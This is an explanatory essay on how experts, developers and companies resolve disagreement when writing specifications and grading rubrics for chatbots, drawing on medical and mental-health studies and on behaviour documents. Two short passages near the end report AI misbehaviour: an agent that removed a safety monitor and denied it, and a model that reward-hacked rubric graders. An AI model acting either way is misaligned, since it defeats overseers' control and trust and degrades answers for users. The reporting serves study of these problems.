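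The Foundation let people decide for themselves how to use the scores. Someone building a bot that undid edits automatically could choose a high threshold, and someone building a list for human patrollers could choose a low one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, an entry in the project's task tracker, describes a change that let ORES supply new thresholds without retraining the models. Perspective's customers could also choose thresholds but had little say over the labels.

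In 2023 the Foundation began moving users from ORES to a new system, Lift Wing. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*, the Foundation's machine learning team offered the Revert Risk models, which predict whether other editors will undo an edit, as a more precise replacement for "damaging" and "good faith". According to a timetable on the Wikimedia mailing list, the goal was to end all use of ORES by January 2024.

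Halfaker, who had left for Microsoft, objected on a Wikimedia mailing list that September. He argued that edits can be reverted without being damaging, and that the new models no longer separated vandals from well-meaning beginners. He also asked whether the community had discussed the change. In his preliminary results, Revert Risk did significantly worse than the old models for patrolling English Wikipedia, though he had not yet published them and was defending his own project.

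Luca Toscano replied for the team that the old models would still run on Lift Wing but would not be developed further. Most were trained on data that was years old, and a small team could not keep hundreds of them up to date. Toscano said that people who had switched their tools to Revert Risk were very happy with it, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of accuracy. The team had also left threshold optimisation out of the temporary replacement for ORES because it found no sign in the logs that anyone relied on that feature.

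His colleague Chris Albon made the stronger argument that a single model that worked in any language could serve every wiki. After years of work, the models built for individual wikis covered only about 33 of 330, and the other communities had none. The two sides disagreed over whether a revert was a fair measure of damage, but the work of maintaining separate models did most to settle the dispute. Albon said the team still hoped to host models that communities built themselves, but it had not yet worked out how a community would show that it agreed on one.

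## What to do when the experts disagree with one another

Like Wikipedia's machine learning team, developers who consult doctors may struggle to establish what the group agrees on. A company that asks experts to write part of a specification often gets several answers, as the rival definitions of sepsis show, and somebody has to turn them into one label, score or rule. The best way to do that depends on why the experts disagree.

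### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested whether psychiatrists agree on what makes a good chatbot reply. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how ill the users were and how openly they described their symptoms. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 replies. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the scoring rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

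The table shows the reliability of each factor, measured by the ICC, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
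| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability was poor (below 0.40) for every factor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do the most damage, but they disagreed nearly as much about everything else. Scores for the most disputed replies were on average 0.60 points away from the mean for the same reply, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD.

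In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook:

- A put safety first and began by asking, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it offered little else.
- B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and not try again.
- C emphasised culture and the user's circumstances, which a chatbot mostly cannot know. C therefore wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

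These outlooks differed most on boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A had given a 4. For A, it was enough that a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A and C disagreed about values, but the rubric probably made the disagreement look larger. A 2 meant the reply had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fits neither description. If the psychiatrists had rated the disclaimer and the recommendation separately, they might have agreed on both ratings and argued only about whether to require the disclaimer.

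The harm scores are also harder to interpret than the paper suggests. A 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave high scores, apparently saw the least danger of the three raters, though Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw the most. C was also the hardest to satisfy on empathy and boundaries. Most harm scores were close to the top of the scale, and when replies differ this little, even small differences between raters produce a low ICC, much as kappa falls when a condition is rare.

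The study's biggest limitation is that it had only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each outlook was held by only one psychiatrist, so the study cannot show how common it is in the profession or separate it from that person's habits. No rater scored the same reply twice, so the study also cannot show how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues present the results as proof that such disagreement can happen, and say that other panels need to repeat the work.

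The psychiatrists also judged single replies with no patient history. B said each rater had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and might imagine a different person. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from missing facts, and a longer conversation could have reduced it.

Clinicians can agree much more closely on other tasks. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians independently rated 40 attempts by AI agents to work through medical cases, and their ratings of overall quality had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.88. They could see each step the agent took and the evidence it received. The study had only two raters, but it suggests that experts don't always disagree about AI systems.

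### Missing facts or different values

In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 20 emergency physicians used very little information to judge how urgently people needed care. The cases included Reddit posts, chatbot conversations and messages to doctors. Five physicians independently rated each case on four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They could also choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable.

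The researchers classified 450 of the 667 cases as consensus cases and 217 as ambiguous. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 for all the cases together, 0.86 for the consensus cases and 0.04 for the ambiguous ones. Some gap between the two groups was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the cases by how much the physicians disagreed.

Another emergency physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases to help explain the disagreement. For each case, the physician chose a level of urgency, then read GPT-5.4's explanation of why the panel disagreed. The physician rated the explanation at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases, but agreed with GPT-5.4's choice of urgency in only ten and with the panel's middle rating in only six.

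In one case, a woman had passed through a doorway near a bat. The physician and GPT-5.4 both thought the decision depended on whether the bat could have touched her, because of the risk of rabies. But the physician would have let her stay at home, while GPT-5.4 would have sent her to the emergency department. The result comes from only one reviewer and 20 unusually difficult cases, so it is suggestive at best, but it shows that two parties can agree on what a decision depends on and still decide differently.

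A doctor could settle part of such a case by asking the woman what happened. Suppose two doctors hear her answer and both put the chance of contact at 1 in 1,000. If one still wants to send her to hospital and the other does not, they disagree about how small a risk justifies the trip. A hospital makes the same value judgement when it sets the threshold for an alert.

Researchers can separate the two by asking experts for both a probability and a recommendation. Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024) did this with Dutch surgeons and surgical residents in *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*. For each of 16 imaginary, very frail patients, participants chose between surgery and palliative care, then estimated the risk of death within 30 days of surgery.

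The participants' risk estimates for two of the patients ranged from 15% to 95%, which is a disagreement about facts. Their recommendations also differed widely. Four surgeons chose palliative care for 10 to 12 of the patients, while four residents chose it for at most three. If two participants both put the risk at 40% and only one would operate, they must differ on something else, such as how they weigh a longer life against pain and confusion. Several participants said that in practice they would also ask the patient and family.

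### Averages and votes

Developers have several ways to combine expert judgments:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A score from each expert | One score |
| Majority vote | A label from each expert | The most common label |
| Discussion to consensus | Each expert's answer and reasons | An answer the group accepts |
| Weighting by tested accuracy | Estimates with ranges, and answers to test questions | One estimate, mostly from the experts who tested best |
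| Keeping the distribution | Every expert's rating | The share of experts behind each answer |
| Choosing a panel | Individual ratings, and facts about who gave them | A predicted verdict for a chosen mix of people |

Averaging the experts' ratings is simple, but it hides how far apart they were. Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 average 3, and so do ratings of 3, 3 and 3. A model trained on averages gets the same signal for a reply that splits the experts as for one they all consider mediocre.

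Averaging can also favour a reply that no expert prefers. In this invented example, three psychiatrists rate four replies to a man who says he cannot see the point of going on:

| Reply | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line number at once | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Asks warmly about what has happened | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Says it is an AI and asks who is nearby to help | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
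| Offers polite, general advice | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

Each psychiatrist prefers a different response, but training on the average would push the model towards general advice. A compromise like this can be reasonable when they disagree about tone, since nobody strongly objects to it. It makes less sense when half would send a patient to hospital immediately and the other half would keep the patient at home, because an appointment in a week or two might satisfy none of them.

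When experts' numerical estimates are averaged, one wild guess can also outweigh dozens of sensible ones. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors can be so extreme that the average may not stabilize as more experts are added.

A majority vote limits the influence of a wild guess, but it treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous decision. If the same group is usually outvoted, its views disappear from the training data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a classifier for toxic comments. Its AUC was 0.95 when researchers tested it against majority labels, and 0.73 once they counted dissenting labels.

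In chatbot training, raters often compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters have different standards, the usual way of training this model in effect combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

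Suppose three experts rank replies X, Y, Z in that order, and two rank them Y, Z, X:

| Reply | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Z | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Y wins, although three of the five experts prefer X to both alternatives. Some people would defend this result because two experts consider X the worst reply and none considers Y the worst. But a developer who uses the standard method may not know that it favours Y.

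### Discussion and tests of accuracy

Experts can also talk until they agree. In the Delphi method, they answer questions anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. Discussion works well when someone has missed a detail or misunderstood a term. The two clinicians in *Seeing Is Not Acting* resolved their differences by reviewing each case record again and applying criteria fixed in advance.

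Seeking consensus works less well when people give way because they are tired or outnumbered. Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion among their psychiatrists might have measured conformity, and that full agreement would have required someone to abandon a clinical philosophy. B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* similarly criticises both committees and the Delphi method for trying to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement.

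That is a good reason not to present a negotiated answer as the truth. But the psychiatrists could have agreed on a rule for one product without agreeing on a philosophy. Hospital staff regularly follow protocols that some of them would have written differently.

If a question has a factual answer, developers can test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known way to do this is Roger Cooke's "classical model". Experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, they give a best estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about one answer in ten. Experts could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. It multiplies each expert's calibration score by their score for narrow ranges to get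 their weight.

Bui and colleagues used this method with the nine participants who completed 14 test questions about death rates among Dutch hip fracture patients. Only two, both residents, were well calibrated, and they received 93% of the weight. The residents in the study typically had four years' experience, compared with 11 for the surgeons. Cooke has written in Resources that forecasting skill does not correlate with status or citations, and this small study's result is consistent with that.

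The weights lowered the estimated risk for the patient the group thought most likely to die from 63%, when everyone counted equally, to 51%. Bui and colleagues suspect that even 63% was too low for this patient, a man in his eighties with severe heart failure, metastatic cancer and end-stage kidney failure. The test questions concerned groups with death rates between 4% and 33%, so a good score was weak evidence of how well a participant could judge much sicker patients.

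There is broader evidence for weighting experts by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions. Compared with giving equal weight to each expert's best estimate, including the experts' stated uncertainty improved forecasts by 46%, and also weighting their answers by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which a developer could do without testing them.

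But no test can show whether A or C was right about disclaimers. A developer who gave C more influence because C was better at predicting suicide attempts would be using C's skill at prediction to settle a question of values.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep every rating and train a model to predict how experts would split, for example that 60% of physicians would recommend a doctor's visit and 40% the emergency department. This preserves the warning that experts disagree, which a single label would remove. Jafari and colleagues recommend that a system act more cautiously or pass the case to a person when disagreement is strong. They also suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before they start, so that developers know the outlook of the expert behind each rating.

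Language models do not reproduce the physicians' range of answers without help. Linzmayer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about each ambiguous case several times and pooled their answers. More than half of the models' answers agreed in 91% of the cases, while the physicians reached a comparable level of agreement in only 8%. The models also tended to recommend more urgent care than the physicians did.

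The main drawback is that a chatbot still has to tell the user something. The percentages alone also do not show who disagrees or why, as Gordon and colleagues point out. Forty per cent could be a random scattering of physicians, or everyone on the panel who has treated a similar patient.

Another option is to keep the model from learning anything from disputed answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes this for training with several AI judges. When the judges strongly disagree about an answer, the method replaces that answer's reward with the average reward for the undisputed answers to the same question, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. This prevents the model from learning from a score that none of the judges gave. But if a developer did the same with psychiatrists, the model could end up with the least guidance on suicide, the topic they disagreed on most.

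Jury learning uses the individual ratings to make a decision. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' survey, which had five toxicity ratings for each of 107,620 comments. The model predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. Whoever runs the system chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or more Black jurors when a comment is about race. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also shows how the jurors split.

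The predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that made the same prediction for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only people's group memberships was off by 0.81 overall, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The researchers then asked online moderators to choose juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White members was nearly three times that of the original raters. These juries changed 14% of the decisions, most often on comments that had divided the raters.

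The method shows whose views are used, but somebody still has to choose those people. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries. The jurors never see the new comment or discuss it with one another. A model predicts their views instead, and its predictions may be wrong. Gordon and colleagues tested the method only on toxic comments and suggest medicine as a future use, but three psychiatrists could not fill a varied jury, and recruiting enough of them would be expensive.

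Jafari and colleagues suggest that a service with a known purpose give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits that purpose. This is easier for a crisis line than for a general-purpose chatbot, whose next user may be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

### Who chooses the method

The same ratings can produce different models depending on how developers combine them, so the method is part of the specification. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every way of training a model on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose it. The choice usually falls to developers because they write the code that turns ratings into training data. Experts may never learn whether the code averages their scores or takes a vote.

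OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reduced responses that fell short of "our desired behavior" by 65–80%. According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), OpenAI defines ideal behaviour in internal guides it calls taxonomies, and the experts who rated the responses agreed 71–77% of the time. Because they disagreed about roughly a quarter of the responses, the size of the improvement depends partly on whose judgment is used.

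Experts could ask to settle the method for handling disagreement before anyone rates anything, when nobody yet knows whose view it will favour. They would need to look at details that seem purely technical. In AcuityBench, for example, the researchers (who included the 20 physicians) squared the gap between each pair of ratings, averaged the results, and classed a case as ambiguous if the average was above 0.75.

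Suppose three physicians say that a patient should see a doctor within 24–48 hours and two say the patient should go to the emergency department now. Six of the ten pairs of physicians differ by one level, so the average difference is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus. The correct answer becomes the middle rating, 24–48 hours, and a chatbot that sends the patient to the emergency department is marked wrong, although two of the five physicians gave the same advice. With a cut-off of 0.5, the case would have been ambiguous and the chatbot would have lost no marks.

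## Expert rubrics and company rules for general-purpose chatbots

People ask ChatGPT about insulin, tenancy law and their marriages, and no single panel of experts could write a specification for all these topics. Developers therefore have their own staff write a behaviour document that applies to every conversation, and hire experts to write rubrics for questions in their fields. Developers can use either to test or train a model.

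### From a doctor's criterion to a reward

The best-known collection of medical rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it has 48,562 criteria. Models generated some of HealthBench's conversations, and others came from people trying to make a chatbot fail.

A British government guide to running *HealthBench* gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. Suppose a physician writes five criteria for a good reply and puts each into a category. (The criteria and both answers here are invented.)

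| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the signs of low blood sugar and how to treat it | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Encourages her to tell her doctor about both fears | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains that insulin needles are short and thin | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions glucose monitors that sound an alarm | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
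| Avoids telling her what dose to take | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The weights come from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who used rubrics like this to train a small language model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was then

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Answer A gets 2.6 / 3.9, or 0.67, and Answer B gets 3.0 / 3.9, or 0.77. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training method reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the average is 0.60, it reinforces both answers, but B more than twice as strongly.

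Answer B is the dangerous one, because it tells a stranger how much insulin to inject. Answer A would score higher only if the weight on that pitfall were above 1.3. Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and a physician who had only labelled the criterion a "pitfall" would not know that other criteria could outweigh it.

The version that worked best dropped the fixed weights. The judge read the whole rubric, including the categories, and gave the answer a single mark out of ten. Such a judge might mark an answer down more for the insulin dose, but nobody can check how much each criterion counted.

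Rubrics seem to help. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on a judge's general impression of each answer.

### Physicians and automated graders

OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to help build HealthBench, but a model grades the responses. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that this grader's agreement with physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.709. The grader did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas.

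Macro-F1 gives equal weight to identifying the criteria an answer meets and the ones it misses. Suppose physicians think an answer meets 80 of 100 criteria. A grader that always replies "met" agrees with them 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it never identifies a missed criterion. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the two verdicts are equally common.

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, built a similar test for Chinese medicine. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, describe how 141 physicians produced 2,500 cases in 36 specialties, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two separate groups of physicians then graded the same answers from 11 models, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The researchers compared the groups with each other and with automated graders:

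| Comparison | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One group of physicians with the other | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 with the physicians | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model, with the physicians | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.83 |

By this measure the automated graders were about as close to the physicians as the physicians were to one another. But GPT-5.1 was much stricter. It marked 37% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. A developer who replaced physicians with GPT-5.1 would lower every model's score, even with the same rubric. Rankings would change less, since GPT-5.1 and the trained Qwen grader agreed on four of the top five models.

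Zheng and colleagues also asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met on average about 10 of the 30 criteria, or a third. The 11 models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria across the full test. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.1 graded the models, though it was a stricter grader than the physicians. The physicians probably wrote what they thought the reader needed, while the rubric rewards covering as much as possible.

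The researchers used the physicians' average to set a minimum. An answer gets no credit until it meets 10 criteria, and its score then rises in equal steps:

score = (criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 16 criteria scores 33%, and one that meets 9 scores zero. The minimum number of criteria is meant to stop answers from earning credit for a few scattered points. The models met 60% of general criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 39% of those about the particular patient. Every criterion counts equally, so an answer could omit the most important warning and still score well. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

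Ismail and colleagues did weight their criteria, from 1 for trivial to 5 for critical. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, and a second clinician reviewed each rubric. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the scenarios. A clinician and three automated graders then judged every answer. If at least two of the automated graders disagreed with the clinician about a criterion, the clinician looked at it again, and the second verdict was final.

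This lets the expert decide each label while using the models to catch slips. The automated graders agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 verdicts. The paper does not make clear whether these figures include the second look. If they do, the process would have raised them, since clinicians sometimes change their minds when challenged.

The three models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%, so the figures exaggerate how badly models do in general. Only ten criteria were trivial. The kind of mistake is still informative. In one scenario, a woman pregnant with twins had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. All three models ruled out the drug labetalol because of her asthma, whereas the clinician wanted them to weigh its benefits against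 the risk to her breathing. The models would have fully met a criterion that only required mentioning the risk.

### The company's own rules

Rubrics like these apply to particular questions, and OpenAI's Model Spec covers everything else. According to OpenAI, dozens of employees have contributed text to it, and many more in departments such as research, safety, policy, legal and communications comment on it. The company was pleasantly surprised by how often they reach real consensus, especially once they describe the trade-off precisely. Much of the work is rewriting existing internal policies in simpler language.

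Outside experts have no formal role in approving the text, but they can influence it. Mental health clinicians from OpenAI's Global Physician Network help shape the company's policies and test how ChatGPT responds. One of the five values in the October 2026 version is care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America. Following professional norms works best where a profession has settled ones, and the three psychiatrists in the previous section had none for disclaimers.

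Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its behaviour document a constitution. It named Amanda Askell, a staff philosopher, as the main author of the version it published in January 2026. The company had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but it decided how to use that feedback.

Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

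Careful readers can interpret the same rules differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They then gave three models the full Model Spec and asked each whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and OpenAI's own o3 in 36%. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters.

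Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than from mistakes. Two examples show how varied these were:

- A parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out established science made it inaccurate.
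- A user asked how a bank's loan-approval algorithm works, and the chatbot gave a simplified example. Claude accepted this as education. o3 considered it financial advice and wanted a disclaimer.

A specialist in financial regulation could do a lot to settle the second case, because the law defines what counts as regulated advice. The first case is mostly about values, and OpenAI would have to decide whether accuracy includes completeness.

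Even when the graders agree, the rules may not be detailed enough. A user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, and all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the graders considered all the responses compliant. An expert's rubric could reward the more helpful refusals.

The researchers chose requests meant to be hard, so the graders would probably agree more often about everyday ones. They also tested a 2025 version of the Model Spec, and OpenAI has since reorganised the document and published its own test scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers most of the edits improvements but complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases.

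### ChatGPT's adult mode

A dispute over erotic content tested how much influence OpenAI's outside advisers have. On 14 October 2025 the company announced a council of researchers in fields such as psychology and child development, whose job was to advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). Some members had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word its alerts to parents. But OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

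The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. He said this was part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that in January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan.

OpenAI did not need the council's consent, but it postponed the launch several times. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported that the project no longer had a launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

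The argument was about a limit on use and was partly factual. OpenAI had made the plan depend on reliable age checks, and the company can test whether these can keep children out. Whether adults should be free to accept the risks for themselves is a question of values, on which psychologists have useful knowledge but no special authority.

The launch is delayed for now, as the council reportedly wanted. This does not show that the council's advice was decisive, since A Crítica attributes the delay to a series of challenges. The members had no power to stop a launch in January and still have none.

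### What changes as models improve

As chatbots handle a wider range of work, no single profession can specify all of it. ClinConsensus needed 141 physicians for medicine in one country, and Zheng and colleagues warn that others would have to check it again before using it elsewhere. Answering the pregnant woman in the labetalol scenario required knowledge of both obstetrics and asthma, and the models earned 7% to 12% of the available marks on her case. A real patient might also ask whether she can lose her job for taking time off, which is a question for an employment lawyer.

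General criteria are a poor substitute for expertise in each field. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with one fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than models trained with a separate rubric for each question.

Experts can also check only a shrinking share of what models produce. That study trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions. With 16 answers to each question and at least seven criteria per rubric, a single pass requires more than 2.2 million verdicts, about 27 times as many as ClinConsensus could compare from each group of physicians.

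An expert also learns less from a model's final answer when the model acts on its own. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An expert who graded only the agent's final message would have had no reason to mark it down.

With longer or stronger training, a model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions. One grader supplied the rewards, and a panel of three stronger models checked its grades.

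With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical model's rewards kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit early in training, and 65% by the end. The model's score on HealthBench peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. Two larger versions of the model showed much the same pattern.

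The most common mistake was giving full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Experts can make this less likely by writing a separate criterion for each requirement. A better grader also helped a great deal. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of the new credits on medical questions, and the share did not grow.

But the model trained with the better grader still learned to give worse answers. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions. When it judged the same answers without the rubric, it preferred those of the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

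| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics had too many requirements and too few prohibitions. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A physician can list ten things a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead.

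The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and no clinician judged the final answers. The panel might have been reacting partly to the answers' length, but the trained model's answers did contain more false claims. Models wrote the training rubrics, but having people write them may not be enough to avoid the imbalance, since 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also rewards answers for including content.

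Ismail and colleagues expect detailed expert rubrics to be harder to exploit than an overall preference score. That may be true, but a developer who pays physicians for a rubric once and then trains against it for months still risks the model learning to exploit it. It would be safer to show the physicians answers from partway through training and ask them to add penalties for whatever has gone wrong.

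Models increasingly help to write the rules as well. Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with ones that OpenAI's models had drafted, by training a model on each and testing it on HealthBench:

| Who wrote the rubrics | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| A model that had a reference answer to each question | 35.9% |
| A model without reference answers | 32.0% |

The gap between the first two is too small to show that the models wrote better rubrics. The third result suggests that the reference answers, which the researchers used as a stand-in for expert supervision, still helped the models. If that holds more widely, a company could ask a physician for one good answer and have a model write most of the criteria. This would save a lot of time, but the physician would have to check that the model's criteria covered what mattered in the answer, such as the absence of an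 insulin dose.

Behaviour documents may need fewer instructions of some kinds. OpenAI once advised its models to show their working before answering hard calculations, and newer models learn to do this in training without being told. But the company argues that greater intelligence cannot determine which trade-offs between values a model should make, so it expects to keep writing those down. It also still decides whose advice to take.

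## The arguments for giving experts, developers, the public or the law the last word

OpenAI can choose whose advice to take because it owns its models. Whether it should have that power is a separate question, which hospitals and lenders also face. Experts, developers, the people affected and public bodies can each make a case for having the last word on a specification. If writing one were purely technical work, developers would be the obvious choice. Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s, when they asked whether scientists have to make value judgements to do science.

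### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should be much surer than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles.

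Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor might want it for a child and a vet for a pet monkey, and a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both.

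Suppose a batch has a 0.1% chance of contamination. If the vet considers a contaminated dose 100 times as bad as a missed vaccination, the vet should use any batch with less than about a 1% chance, including this one. If the doctor considers it 10,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.01%, so the doctor sends the batch back.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and must have judged that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that they might be fatal to it.

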